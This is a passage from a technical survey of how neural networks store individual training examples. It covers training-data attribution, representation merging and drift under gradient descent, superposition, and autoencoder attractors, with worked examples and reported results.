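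Even in a simple linear model, the trained network doesn't determine how much each example contributed. Suppose a model multiplies each of two inputs by its own weight and adds the results. Both weights start at 0. The training examples are x₁ = (1, 0) with target 1, x₂ = (1, 1) with target 3, and x₃ = (0, 1) with target 2. Only the weights (1, 2) fit all three.

For a linear model, the gradient of the output is just the input, so the tangent kernel is the dot product of two inputs and never changes. The weights aᵢ therefore don't depend on the query, and Domingos's formula gives a genuine kernel machine. Each step on an example adds a multiple of that example to the weights, so

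final weights = c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + c₃x₃

where cᵢ is the total share of example i. Suppose a run trains on x₁ and x₂ until it fits both. Since (1, 2) = −1 × (1, 0) + 2 × (1, 1), their shares are −1 and 2. When the run moves on to x₃, the error there is already zero, so x₃ has a share of 0. Starting with x₁ and x₃ instead gives shares of 1, 0 and 2. Gradient flow on all three at once, with squared error, gives 0, 1 and 1.

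| Training order | Shares of x₁, x₂, x₃ | Final weights | Contributions to the output for (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂, then x₃ | −1, 2, 0 | (1, 2) | −2 + 6 + 0 = 4 |
| x₁ and x₃, then x₂ | 1, 0, 2 | (1, 2) | 2 + 0 + 2 = 4 |
| All three together | 0, 1, 1 | (1, 2) | 0 + 3 + 1 = 4 |

The three runs produce identical models, but x₁ lowers the output for (2, 1) by 2 in the first run, raises it by 2 in the second and has no net effect in the third. The shares therefore depend on the history of the run and can't be determined from the finished model's weights or activations alone.

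This ambiguity arises because there are three examples and only two weights. If the examples were linearly independent, a linear model would have only one possible set of shares. Large networks can have more weights than training examples, but their shares may still not be unique, because their gradients change during training and an example can contribute different gradients in different runs. Bell and colleagues also say that their kernel isn't guaranteed to be unique. For example, changing the weights one at a time between successive settings, instead of along a straight line, would give another kernel machine with the same outputs.

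### Recovering training cases from a representation

Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Preserve Case Structure?*, use the representation at a single checkpoint instead of the training path. They start with a theory from economics in which people judge an action by how well it turned out in similar past cases. Each training example, or case, has a return for every available action, and the network learns to predict these returns.

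After training, Yan and colleagues freeze the network and record its last hidden layer for every training case. They then fit a linear model that predicts the returns from these activations, using ridge regression, which is least squares with a small penalty on large weights. The fitted prediction is always a weighted sum of the training returns, so it can be written as

score(x, action) = Σᵢ αᵢ(x) × return of that action in case i

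α(x) = Φ(ΦᵀΦ + λI)⁻¹φ(x)

Here φ(x) is the query's representation, Φ is the matrix whose rows are the training cases' representations, I is the identity matrix and λ sets the size of the penalty. The coefficient αᵢ(x) is the weight of case i in the decision about x.

Such a decomposition exists for any representation, even an untrained network's, so finding one is not evidence that the network has stored its training examples. How well the fitted sum reproduces the network's own scores can vary. R² measures this match: it is 1 when the match is perfect and below 0 when the match is worse than predicting the average. In an artificial task with 500 training cases and three actions, R² was 0.9998 for the trained network's representation and −0.67 for an untrained network's.

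Yan and colleagues repeated the procedure at several checkpoints and listed the 30 cases with the largest coefficients, positive or negative, at each one. They then compared each list with the list from the end of training. They measured overlap as the number of cases on both lists divided by the number on at least one list, averaged over five seeds.

| Epoch | R² for the network's scores | Overlap with the final top 30 |
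|---|---|---|
| 1 | far below 0 | 0.43 |
| 500 | 0.981 | 0.54 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| 2,000 | 1.000 | 1 (compared with itself) |

At epoch 500, the sum already reproduced the scores almost perfectly, but the list of the 30 leading cases was still changing. Only about 21 of them were also on the final list, rising to about 25 by epoch 1,000. A change of coordinates can't explain the changes in the list, because rotating the representation leaves the coefficients unchanged. About 18 of the final 30 were on the list after the first epoch, when the network had learned almost nothing, so much of the overlap probably comes from similarities among the inputs.

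It is also unclear how much the leading cases matter. Yan and colleagues refitted the linear model without the ten cases that most supported a decision. The preference for the chosen action hardly changed, and the effect was not clearly different from that of removing ten random cases. They did not retrain the network without those cases, which would have been a stronger test.

### How an example's influence changes during training

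An example's contribution can change direction within a single run. In the first run of the linear model, the early steps on x₁ raise the first weight because the output for x₁ is too low. The steps on x₂ then push this weight above 1, and later steps on x₁ lower it. The total share of x₁ is −1, even though its early contributions are positive.

*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) reports similar reversals in a small network that learned the features of eight living things. The network learned to separate animals from plants first, then mammals from birds, then individual species. Lee and colleagues retrained it without the dog and compared the loss on every other item throughout training. The dog helped the network learn about the sparrow while the network was learning to separate animals from plants, but hindered it later, when the network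 had to separate mammals from birds. The influence tended to peak as the network began to learn a new distinction.

They then removed the dog for only 100 epochs at a time. Removing it around epoch 3,000 hurt learning about the cat the most, while removing it around epoch 6,000 helped the most.

Their explanation treats training as a move between two kinds of solution, U and V. They measure the influence between two examples by sampling many weight settings near a checkpoint and checking whether the losses on the two examples rise and fall together. If a fraction π of the sampled settings are of type U, the covariance of the two losses includes the term

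π(1 − π) × Δᵢ × Δⱼ

where Δᵢ is the difference in example i's average loss between U and V. This term is largest when π is one half, so influence can peak in the middle of a transition. It is positive if both examples fit the same solution better and negative if they fit different ones. The theory describes an idealised form of Bayesian learning, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that its link to actual gradient descent is still a gap.

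In the Pythia language models, Lee and colleagues found that the influence among tokens that continue a pattern from earlier in the text grew from about step 128, peaked around step 30,000 and then fell. These are averages over a class of tokens, so they don't show what happens to any single passage. Lee and colleagues also warn that adding up an example's influence over all of training can let opposite effects cancel. The same applies to the path-kernel formula, where a term near zero may belong to an example that had large, opposite effects at two different stages.

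### What an exact decomposition shows about storage

In plain gradient descent, the decomposition traces every change in a network's output to the gradients of individual training examples. Eichin and colleagues prove that the same holds for activations inside the network, with weight decay as an extra term. In principle, one could write A's representation at a given layer as its starting value plus a contribution from each training example, and measure how much of the total comes from A itself.

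But an example can make a large contribution without the network storing anything specific to it. In the linear model, if we leave out any one of the three examples and train on the other two until the model fits them, the weights are still (1, 2). So by the leave-one-out test, the model has memorised none of the examples, even though some had shares as large as 2.

A large contribution also doesn't mean that the effect has lasted. In the four-weight network, A's step added 0.2 to w₁, and C's step then removed about half of it. In the sum, A's term still reflects the full 0.2, and C's effect appears as a separate, negative term. Even if later examples had completely undone A's effect, A's term would be the same size. The sum also doesn't show whether training would restore A's effect after a disturbance, because that depends on the gradients at weight settings the run may never have visited.

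## Theory: how training moves the representations of examples, during and after learning

To predict whether an example's representation will survive further training or return after a disturbance, we need to know where gradient descent tends to move it. Researchers have worked this out for some simplified cases: two examples on their own, two-layer networks, and networks that keep training after they finish learning.

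### Two examples with nearby representations

*When Representations Align* (van Rossem and Saxe, 2024) splits a network at one of its hidden layers. The encoder turns an input into a representation at that layer, and the decoder turns the representation into an output. The paper assumes that the network is flexible enough for both parts to behave like arbitrary smooth functions, so the analysis doesn't depend on the details of the architecture. It also assumes that the representations of two inputs are close enough for linear approximations to hold between them, and that they move together or apart without rotating. In this model, gradient descent acts directly on the slopes of these approximations.

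Let X be the squared distance between the two inputs and T the squared distance between their targets. These are fixed. Training changes H, the squared distance between the representations, and P, the squared distance between the outputs. It also changes a measure of mismatch:

m = P − (difference in outputs) · (difference in targets)

If the two differences point the same way, m is positive when the outputs are too far apart and negative when they are too close. The three quantities change at the rates

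dH/dt = −(X/τ₁) m

dP/dt = −m (H/τ₂ + XP/(τ₁H))

dm/dt = −(H/2τ₂)(3m − P + T) − (X/2τ₁)(P + m) m/H

where τ₁ and τ₂ set how slowly the encoder and the decoder learn. These two constants are the only place where the architecture matters. The first equation says that the representations approach each other when the outputs are too far apart and separate when they are too close. If H₀ and P₀ are the starting values, the system settles at

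H = A/2 + √(A²/4 + (τ₂/τ₁)XT),  where A = H₀ − (τ₂/τ₁)XP₀/H₀

Suppose the inputs are 1 apart, both parts learn at the same speed, and the decoder starts by shrinking every difference to a fifth of its size. The outcome depends on the targets and on how far apart the random starting weights put the two representations:

| Starting distance | Targets | Final distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | the same | 0 |
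| 0.1 | 1 apart | 0.99 |
| 0.3 | the same | 0.22 |

Two examples therefore merge if they have the same target and A is negative, which requires small starting weights in the encoder. This is because training can correct a wrong output either by changing the decoder or by moving the representation towards a neighbour that already has the right output. With large starting weights, the representations are too far apart for moving them to help much, and they mostly keep the arrangement that the random weights gave them.

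After van Rossem and Saxe fitted the two constants, the equations matched the training of several deep architectures on two examples. They also tested the theory on XOR, a task with four examples and two possible outputs. With small starting weights, a 20-layer network merged the representations of both pairs of examples that share an output, as predicted, but a two-layer network merged only one pair. On handwritten digits, the predicted distances among 100 images correlated at 0.70 with the measured ones, after they corrected predictions that no real set of points could satisfy. Van Rossem and Saxe see no clear way to extend the theory to large datasets.

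The theory's prediction only partly supports the individual-storage account. Two similar cat pictures, both labelled "cat", should lose their separate representations at the layer in question. If one of them is labelled "truck", the two must keep separate representations. An example keeps its own representation when its target conflicts with the targets of similar examples, not merely because it is a distinct item of data.

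A follow-up shows that separate representations can also be temporary. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained a recurrent network to read a sequence one symbol at a time and report whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. The training set contained every sequence of up to 10 symbols. At first the network developed a separate hidden state for each training sequence. When the training loss reached zero, the states began to merge, and once enough had merged, the network gave correct answers for sequences as long as 10,000 symbols. In all 103,460 pairs that merged, the two sequences required the same output after every possible continuation. Some pairs that could have merged never did, so the final network still had more states than it needed.

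The merging required enough training data and small starting weights. Without them, the network fitted the training data but kept its states separate and performed at chance on long sequences. But the theory may not fully carry over to language models. In a one-layer transformer trained on modular subtraction, van Rossem and Saxe found merging in the attention pattern but no clear merging in the hidden layer.

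### Learning in stages

Some distinctions between examples also take much longer to learn than others. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026) study why the loss often stays level for a long time, drops suddenly, and then levels off again. A saddle is a point in the loss landscape where the slope is zero but the loss still falls in some directions. Wide networks have saddles at which they compute the same function as a fully trained narrower network. For instance, two hidden units with identical weights receive identical gradients and stay identical, so the network behaves as if it had one fewer unit. A network that starts with small weights can move from near one such saddle to near the next, gaining one or a few effective units each time.

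In a two-layer linear network, the data determine the order of learning. Multiplying each example's target by its input and averaging over the training set gives a matrix, which we can split into input-output patterns, each with a strength s (its singular value). While the weights are small, a pattern grows in proportion to eˢᵗ, so one that starts at size δ takes about ln(1/δ)/s to reach full size. When the strongest pattern, with strength s₁, reaches full size, a pattern with strength s₂ has reached only about δ^(1 − s₂/s₁), which is about 0.03 if δ = 0.001 and s₂ is half of s₁.

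The network therefore learns examples that fit no simple pattern more slowly. Suppose 500 of 1,000 examples share one input and one target, and a single odd example has an input and a target at right angles to all the others. If all these vectors have length 1, the shared pattern has a strength of 500/1,000 = 0.5 and the odd example's pattern has a strength of 0.001. The network takes 500 times as long to learn the odd example as the shared pattern. When the shared pattern reaches full size, the odd example's pattern has hardly grown.

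*Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks* (2025) proves that, with one common way of scaling the starting weights, overfitting begins only after a time that grows without limit as the network gets wider. This result also suggests that wide networks store details peculiar to one example late in training, so a run that stops early may never store them.

These stages don't occur in every network. Large random starting weights generally prevent them, and a linear network learns patterns of equal strength at the same time. Self-attention is the mechanism in transformers that combines information from different positions. In a simplified form of it, the units with the largest starting weights grow first, so the order in which units develop depends on the random seed. Zhang and colleagues analyse the timing only in two-layer networks, although they observed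 similar stages in some deeper ones.

### Movement along a set of equally good weights

Representations can continue to change after the loss has stopped falling. Neuroscientists first described this kind of change in animals, whose neurons can gradually change their responses to a smell or a place while behaviour stays the same. *Learning continually with representational drift* (van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues, 2025) defines representational drift as a change in the representations of a task that accumulates over time without a change in performance. This definition excludes learning and forgetting, which change performance, and noise that averages out.

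The smallest case is a network with two weights. It multiplies its input x by b to get a hidden activation, then multiplies that by a, so the output is a·b·x. If the target equals the input, all settings with ab = 1 have zero error and form a valley floor like the one for example A. Moving from a = 1, b = 1 to a = 0.5, b = 2 doubles the hidden activation for every input but leaves the output unchanged.

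Whether training would make this move is another matter. Let r be the output minus the target. With half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of ε, one step changes a by −εrbx and b by −εrax. Multiplying this out gives

new (a² − b²) = (1 − ε²r²x²) × old (a² − b²)

In gradient flow, the ε² term disappears and a² − b² never changes, so the weights can't get from (1, 1), where a² − b² is 0, to (0.5, 2), where it is −3.75. Small finite steps shrink a² − b² towards 0 whenever r isn't zero. If the targets contain random errors, r keeps varying even when ab = 1, and training slowly brings the weights from (0.5, 2) back towards (1, 1).

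In *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2024) prove a much more general version for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes each step on a random example or mini-batch. For a broad class of changes to the weights that leave the loss the same, including this kind of rescaling, the noise in SGD pushes the weights towards a single balance point, wherever they started. The balance therefore recovers after a disturbance. But the balance point depends on noise from the whole dataset, so the recovery restores the relative scale of the layers, not the trace of any one example. The recovery also stops if the network fits every example exactly, because r is then always zero.

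### Fluctuation and diffusion

A layer with several units can also rotate, and balancing the scale of the layers does nothing to prevent this. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, calculated how fast such a rotation happens. Their network is linear and learns to reproduce its input. A matrix U maps the input to a hidden layer at least as wide as the input, and a matrix W maps the hidden layer to the output. Each step uses one newly drawn input, and the loss is

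½‖x − WUx‖² + (γ/2)(‖W‖² + ‖U‖²)

The second term is weight decay, with strength γ. Rotating the hidden layer changes U and W, but the changes cancel in the output and the size of the weights stays the same, so the loss doesn't change. The minimum-loss weights therefore form a continuous set, like the curve ab = 1.

Each random step of SGD can push the weights off this set, but the loss is higher there, so later steps bring them back. The weights therefore fluctuate around the set with a variance proportional to ε. Nothing brings them back when they move along the set, so small random movements accumulate, a process called diffusion.

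The diffusion is very slow. Exactly on the set, the gradient has no component along it. A component appears only once a fluctuation has moved the weights off the set, and it grows in proportion to how far they have moved. The average squared movement along the set is therefore proportional to ε² from the step itself, times another factor of ε from the variance of the fluctuation. For n independent inputs drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1, Pashakhanloo and Koulakov obtain

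variance of a representation's length = εγ²/2

diffusion rate = ε³γ⁴(n − 1)(n + 2) / (16(1 − γ))

The diffusion rate is half the average squared angle, in radians, that a representation turns per step. With n = 3 and both ε and γ equal to 0.1, a representation typically turns by about 10 degrees in 220,000 steps. Halving the learning rate reduces the turn to about 3.5 degrees over the same number of steps.

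They then showed the network the same input with probability α and random inputs the rest of the time. The frequent input's representation drifted more slowly than those of the random inputs. For α = 0.5 and large n, their formulas give it slightly less than half the drift rate of a random input's representation and a tenth of the variance in length.

This suggests that repetition stabilises an example's representation, but the effect is tiny for rare examples. When α is small, the difference in drift rate is about 1.25α of the total, or roughly one part in a million for an example that makes up a millionth of the data. The stability also isn't specific to the example, because a linear network treats all inputs along the same line alike. A new input pointing in the same direction as the frequent one would have an equally stable representation.

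### Drift caused by irrelevant inputs

An example's representation can also drift because of parts of the data that the network has learned to ignore. In *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, Pashakhanloo (2025) analyses four kinds of network. One is a linear network that reproduces its n-dimensional input through a hidden layer with only p units, so it keeps the p directions in which the data vary most and discards the rest. If the data have variance 1 in each direction it keeps and a much smaller variance λ in each direction it discards,

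diffusion rate ≈ ε³λ²(p − 1)(n − p)/32

The drift disappears when λ is zero. A typical input has components in both the directions the network keeps and those it discards. The network can't reproduce the discarded part, and the resulting error keeps producing gradients that disturb the weights for the part it keeps.

For a two-layer network that learns a task using k of its n input directions, Pashakhanloo finds

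diffusion rate ≈ ε³γ⁴(k − 1)(k + 2 + (n − k)λ/2)/16

With two relevant directions and 80 irrelevant ones, each with variance 0.1, the term in brackets rises from 4 to 8, so the irrelevant inputs double the drift.

Pashakhanloo also tested the theory on images of handwritten digits reduced to 20 dimensions. As the hidden layer of the reproducing network grew, the drift first increased, because there were more directions in which to rotate. It then decreased, reaching zero at 20 units, when the layer was large enough to keep all 20 dimensions. So how long an example's representation lasts can depend on features of other examples that are irrelevant to the task.

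### Rotations and changes in the relations between examples

In Pashakhanloo and Koulakov's model, the diffusion rotates all the representations together, which preserves the distances and angles between them. Only the fluctuations change them, and the effects of the fluctuations average out. Rotation-invariant scores such as CKA would therefore stay high however far the representations drifted.

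Weight decay can determine whether the training data fix how a network arranges its examples. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) describes all the minimum-loss weights of a two-layer linear network. In general, these weights allow almost any arrangement of the training examples in the hidden layer, including one in the shape of an elephant. But among the solutions with the smallest total squared weights, which weight decay favours, the data fix how the examples are arranged relative to one another, leaving only a rotation or reflection free. The relative arrangement is also fixed in the solutions least sensitive to noise in the weights. Requiring good performance on new data, or resistance to noise in the inputs, does not fix it.

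Braun and colleagues took a ReLU network trained on handwritten digits and rearranged its activations for 1,024 training images into the shape of two elephants, without changing the predicted class of any training image. The result shows how much a change in weights can rearrange the activations while the predicted classes stay the same. Because they used a special optimisation procedure, it doesn't show that ordinary training would make such changes.

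Ordinary training can use some of it. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, start with inputs on a circle and four ReLU units whose preferred directions are 90 degrees apart. Let φ be the angle by which all four preferred directions are turned. A suitable decoder can recover the input perfectly for any φ. But for two inputs 90 degrees apart, the dot product of the representations is

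sin φ × cos φ

This is 0 when φ is 0 and 0.5 when φ is 45 degrees. Each representation has length 1 in both cases, so the angle between the two changes from 90 to 60 degrees. Rotating the hidden layer would not change this angle. When Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth continued training a small network of this kind with SGD and weight decay, φ drifted, and so did the relations between examples.

More units usually reduce the effect. With 16 evenly spaced units, the largest possible range of the cosine falls from 0.5 to about 0.025. This may be why Pashakhanloo found stable relations in an earlier circle network with 10 hidden units, even though the individual units' responses kept changing. But in one network with 15 units, noisy training lined the units up in four directions, and the relations then varied as much as with four units.

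Drift of this kind requires data with a symmetry, such as pictures that are equally likely at every angle, and a task that respects that symmetry. When it occurs, a per-example score such as PNKA could fall even though the network has lost no information about the example.

### Large networks and decaying learning rates

The formulas for drift assume a linear network. Such a network can't memorise an exception like C in the four-weight network, which lies on the same line as examples that follow the rule. The formulas therefore describe how shared directions move, and don't cover the unusual examples for which individual storage is most plausible. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov expect nonlinear networks to drift too, and more slowly for frequent inputs, but they leave this to future work.

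The assumption of online data, with a new input at every step, also matters. In Pashakhanloo and Koulakov's model, the network would fit every input exactly if there were no weight decay. The gradients would then be zero and the drift would stop, which is why γ⁴ appears in the formula. A large network that exactly fits a fixed set of training images could stop drifting for the same reason. Large language models are different because they train on far more text than they could fit exactly, as Ziyin and colleagues point out. But their loss is usually still falling when training ends, so much of the change in their representations is learning, not drift. These models are also generally trained with optimisers such as AdamW, to which these formulas don't apply.

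The formulas assume a small, constant learning rate ε, whereas most large training runs reduce it towards the end. If the formulas continue to hold as ε falls, the fluctuations shrink in proportion to ε and the diffusion rate in proportion to ε³. Reducing the learning rate linearly to zero would then cut the total diffusion to a quarter of what a constant rate would produce, and 15/16 of it would occur in the first half of the period. The representations would stop wherever the random walk had left them. Two late checkpoints may therefore look alike only because the steps between them were tiny. One could test whether a representation is stable in a stronger sense by raising the learning rate again and checking whether the representation stays where it is.

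## Experiments on small networks that store their training examples

The formulas for drift describe linear networks, which can't store an exception to a rule. Some small nonlinear networks can store every training example separately, and researchers can see where each one is stored. These networks provide the clearest evidence for the individual-storage account, but in several of them shared features replace separate storage as the training set grows.

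### Examples at the corners of a polygon

In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction and letting the directions overlap. A language model that instead memorised text by assigning one neuron to each passage would soon run out of neurons. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) studied superposition in networks trained on small datasets and found that a direction can represent a single training example. Such a direction is called a data point feature, while a direction for a pattern that many examples share is called a generalising feature.

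Their artificial inputs have 10,000 features. Each feature is zero with probability 0.999 and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1, so a typical input has about 10 active features. Henighan and colleagues rescaled every input to length 1 and trained a network to squeeze it into two numbers and then rebuild it:

h = Wx,  output = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here W is a table of weights with two rows and 10,000 columns, and b is a list of 10,000 adjustable offsets.

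A hidden vector h of two numbers can't represent 10,000 unrelated features, but with few training examples, the network only has to distinguish those examples. In small datasets, the hidden vectors formed a regular polygon with one corner per example. The columns of W, which give the direction of each feature, looked disordered.

A case with four examples shows why a polygon works. Suppose the examples have no active features in common, and W maps them to the corners of a square, each at distance 1 from the centre. Multiplying one corner by Wᵀ gives a mixture of the four examples, in which each example's weight is the dot product of its corner and the chosen corner. For the first example, the weights are 1 for itself, 0 for its two neighbours and −1 for the example opposite. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so the output is exactly the first example.

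With more corners, the neighbours' weights become positive and the offsets in b have to cancel them. This still works if the corners are further out. Thirty examples need a distance of about 6.8, and the hidden vectors in the experiments were longest at around 30 examples. With unlimited numerical precision, the network could memorise any number of such examples in two dimensions.

The square works equally well whichever examples are neighbours. Two examples could be next to each other in one run and opposite each other in the next, and no rotation or reflection would make the two squares match. Each example would have its own direction in both runs, but its relations to the others would differ, so data point features can be specific to an example without being reproducible across runs. Henighan and colleagues didn't test this, though in some experiments they trained several networks from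 different starting weights and kept the one with the lowest loss.

### The change from examples to shared features

To follow the change as the dataset grows, Henighan and colleagues defined the dimensionality of a training example:

Dᵢ = ‖hᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (ĥᵢ · hⱼ)²

Here ĥᵢ is hᵢ rescaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all training examples, including i. The result is roughly the fraction of a dimension devoted to example i, and it equals 1 if every other example is at right angles to example i. In the square, the sum is 1 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 2, so each example has a dimensionality of ½. In a regular polygon with T corners, each example has a dimensionality of 2/T. Applying the same formula to the columns of W gives each feature's dimensionality.

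In small datasets, the examples' dimensionalities were close to 2/T. With about 5,000 or more examples, five features stood out and formed a pentagon, while the network largely ignored the other 9,995. The five had dimensionalities below the expected 2/5, probably because the many small contributions from the ignored features add up. Between about 700 and 5,000 examples, neither pattern was clean. The test loss also rose to a peak in this range before falling again, which is known as double descent.

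Two outside researchers repeated the experiment in comments published with the paper. Adam Jermyn found the same three stages, but his messy range ran from about 100 to about 20,000 examples, and test loss in that range reached 5,000, compared with about 1.01 in the original. Neither Jermyn nor the original team could explain the differences. Marius Hobbhahn used a tenth as many features, each active more often, and found very similar polygons. The change is well supported, but the dataset size at which it happens remains uncertain.

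Jermyn also tested what determines that size. Changing the strength of weight decay had no effect on it. Networks began to represent the shared features once each had appeared about 10 times in the training set, which takes about 10,000 examples when each feature is active once in 1,000. This rule was less exact for networks with more than two hidden dimensions.

A single network can contain both kinds of feature. Jermyn trained a network on 30,000 examples, one of which appeared five times. The network learned a separate direction for that example alongside four generalising features, without the fifth that would normally complete the pentagon. Examples that appeared only two or three times did not get their own directions. Five copies in 30,000 were enough to displace a shared feature here, whereas repeating a rare example barely stabilised its representation in the linear networks of the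 previous section.

Henighan and colleagues chose a setup that favours memorisation, to make the effect as strong as possible. Two random examples in their data share an active feature only about 1% of the time, so nearly all pairs are at right angles. Real photographs or sentences have far more in common. The researchers describe their account of memorisation as naive and leave open whether it applies to real models.

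### Testing whether an example is an attractor

An autoencoder is a network trained to output its own input. Because the output is the same kind of thing as the input, we can feed it back in and repeat. A training example that the network reproduces exactly is a fixed point, but it may or may not be an attractor. Repeatedly applying 1 + x/2, which has a slope of 0.5, led back to its fixed point at 2 in an earlier example. A function with a slope of 1.1 can have the same fixed point:

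g(x) = 2 + 1.1(x − 2)

Starting from 3, applying g repeatedly gives 3.1, 3.21 and 3.331. Each application multiplies the distance from 2 by the slope, so after ten applications the distance is about 2.6, compared with about 0.001 for the function with slope 0.5. Both functions fit the training example 2 perfectly, but repeated applications of g move a disturbed input further from it.

For an image, the Jacobian replaces the slope. Its eigenvalues are the factors by which it multiplies small changes in particular directions. The image is an attractor if all of them are below 1 in size, because every small enough disturbance then dies out, but not if any is above 1. The set of starting points that lead to an attractor is its basin of attraction, and the eigenvalues don't measure the basin's size.

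Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 10 layers of 1,024 units on 500 small colour photographs until the error was below 10⁻⁸. All 500 photographs passed the eigenvalue test. When they added noise or covered part of a photograph with coloured squares, applying the network repeatedly usually restored the original. Even with half the image corrupted, this worked far more often than chance would predict. Some failed attempts ended at a different training photograph that looked similar.

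They also searched for spurious attractors, meaning attractors that are not training examples. They started from 40,000 new photographs and 20,000 images of random noise and found none, though other autoencoders they trained did have them. In a related experiment with handwritten digits, applying the network once to a new digit could return something very like that digit, but applying it repeatedly led to a training image. A single application could therefore give the false impression that the network had learned to copy any digit rather than stored particular ones.

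A low error was not enough to produce this behaviour. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained networks of various sizes on 100 handwritten digits, all to an error below 10⁻⁸, and counted the attractors among them:

| Depth | Width 128 | Width 256 | Width 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| 16 | 22 | 38 | 49 |
| 31 | 92 | 90 | 99 |

The shallowest networks reproduced all 100 digits but stored none of them as attractors. Yet when Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 512 units to output the next digit in a fixed loop, instead of the same digit, it could recover all 100. They prove in a simplified case that the factor by which the whole loop scales a disturbance is the product of the factors for each step. Factors of 0.5 and 1.1, for instance, give 0.55, so the loop can shrink a disturbance even if one step enlarges it. A failed attractor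 test therefore doesn't mean that the network is too small to store the examples.

### The choice among perfect fits

Radhakrishnan and colleagues solved one case exactly. An autoencoder with one hidden layer learns a single example x of length 1, starting from weights that point along x. If all k hidden units begin with the same ingoing weight v and outgoing weight u, they stay identical, and the network fits the example when

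u φ(v) = 1/k

where φ is the function each unit applies to its input. The largest eigenvalue is then

λ = v φ′(v) / φ(v)

where φ′ is the slope of φ. With two units and the sigmoid function φ(v) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ), gradient flow from u = v = 1 ends at u ≈ 0.70 and v ≈ 0.93. This gives λ ≈ 0.26, so the example is an attractor.

But u ≈ 4.19 and v = −2 also satisfy the first equation. These weights give λ ≈ −1.76, so each application would enlarge a disturbance by 76% and reverse its direction. Gradient descent would stay at these weights if it started there, because the error is zero. Radhakrishnan and colleagues prove that such weights exist for many choices of φ. So whether attractors appear depends on which perfect fit training reaches, and that depends partly on the starting weights.

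In *Associative Memory in Iterated Overparameterized Sigmoid Autoencoders*, Jiang and Pehlevan (2020) extended the theory to several examples by studying extremely wide networks, in which the tangent kernel hardly changes during training. They assumed that all input vectors have the same length r and found that the outcome depends on r.

For short inputs, a sigmoid unit is almost linear. A network of such units that reproduces two training examples also reproduces every weighted average of them, so it does not correct a disturbance that moves one example slightly towards another. With n examples there are n − 1 independent directions like this, each with an eigenvalue of 1. Jiang and Pehlevan's results match this count: in networks with 10 inputs trained on 2, 5 and 8 examples of length 1, they found about 10%, 40% and 70% of the eigenvalues near 1. Their analysis shows that attractors can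 fail to form when r < 2√d, where r is the length of the examples and d is the number of inputs. For 32 inputs, this limit is about 11.

As the input length r grows, the tangent kernel between an example and itself keeps growing, while the kernel between two different examples levels off. The examples then have almost no influence on one another, and the largest eigenvalue is at most ½ in the limit. Simulations with wide networks approached this value, and longer inputs also had larger basins. Multiplying every pixel value by a constant can therefore change whether an image counts as stored, although it adds no information.

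When a network stores a single example, training has even less to do. Before training, a two-layer sigmoid network of this kind already shrinks differences between inputs by about half or more, and deeper ones shrink them further. Jiang and Pehlevan show that, under certain conditions, training on one example leaves the Jacobian close to its starting value. Training then mainly moves a fixed point to the example, and the attraction comes from the random starting weights. This can't explain the 500 photographs, because a function that shrinks all distances has only one fixed point. Training must have created their separate basins.

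### Limits of the attractor test

The test works only when the loss is close to zero. Suppose an autoencoder is trained on the number 2 and returns 2.1 for it. With a slope of 0.5, the fixed point moves to 2.2, which is close enough to recognise. With a slope of 0.99, it moves to 12. Large models trained on large datasets rarely fit each example closely enough to avoid this problem, and the main experiment used only 500 photographs.

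The test also requires the input and output to be of the same kind, which rules out image classifiers.

More importantly, the attractor test disturbs the input while the weights stay fixed. Recovering an example shows that the trained network's function contains it. It doesn't show whether the example would survive training on other data, whether its trace would return after someone perturbed the weights, or whether a second training run would represent it the same way in the hidden layers. Two autoencoders could have the same 500 photographs as attractors but very different hidden activations.

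### Attractors during training

Fumero, Moschella and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models*, apply the same idea to a hidden layer. They divide an autoencoder into an encoder E, which compresses the input to a short list of numbers z, and a decoder D, which turns z back into an image. Decoding z and then encoding the result moves it to a new position, f(z) = E(D(z)). They call the arrows f(z) − z at every point a latent vector field. Following these arrows leads to the attractors.

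They tracked this field while training an autoencoder on handwritten digits, using 5,000 training images, 5,000 test images and 5,000 points of random noise as starting points. At first, all the starting points led to the same attractor. The number of attractors then grew, and for training and test images it levelled off at about the same time as the test loss. Attractors reached from noise took longer to settle, but gradually came to resemble those reached from training images.

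Fumero and colleagues describe this as a change from memorisation to generalisation, because early attractors decoded to images that closely matched a training image, and later ones matched less well. But when thousands of training images lead to the same few attractors, most have no attractor of their own, so the network hasn't memorised them in the sense of storing each example. A typical-looking digit can also resemble its nearest training image without being a copy. Comparing the decoded attractors with their nearest images in an equally large set of unseen digits would show how much of the match is specific to the training data.

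Fumero and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they varied the length of z from 2 to 512 numbers in 30 networks. With 2 to 16 numbers, the attractors were closest to training images and the test error was highest. The narrow middle layer left these networks too little room to fit the data well, so this was not ordinary overfitting. They interpret the attractors as prototypes that summarise the data, which is closer to the shared-features account.

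A result from the pretrained autoencoder inside the image generator Stable Diffusion fits this reading. Fumero and colleagues found 4,096 of the autoencoder's attractors by starting from noise, then combined them to reconstruct images from six datasets, including satellite and medical images. The attractors gave better reconstructions than the same number of random directions. They therefore hold general information about images, but the experiment didn't link any of them to a particular training image.

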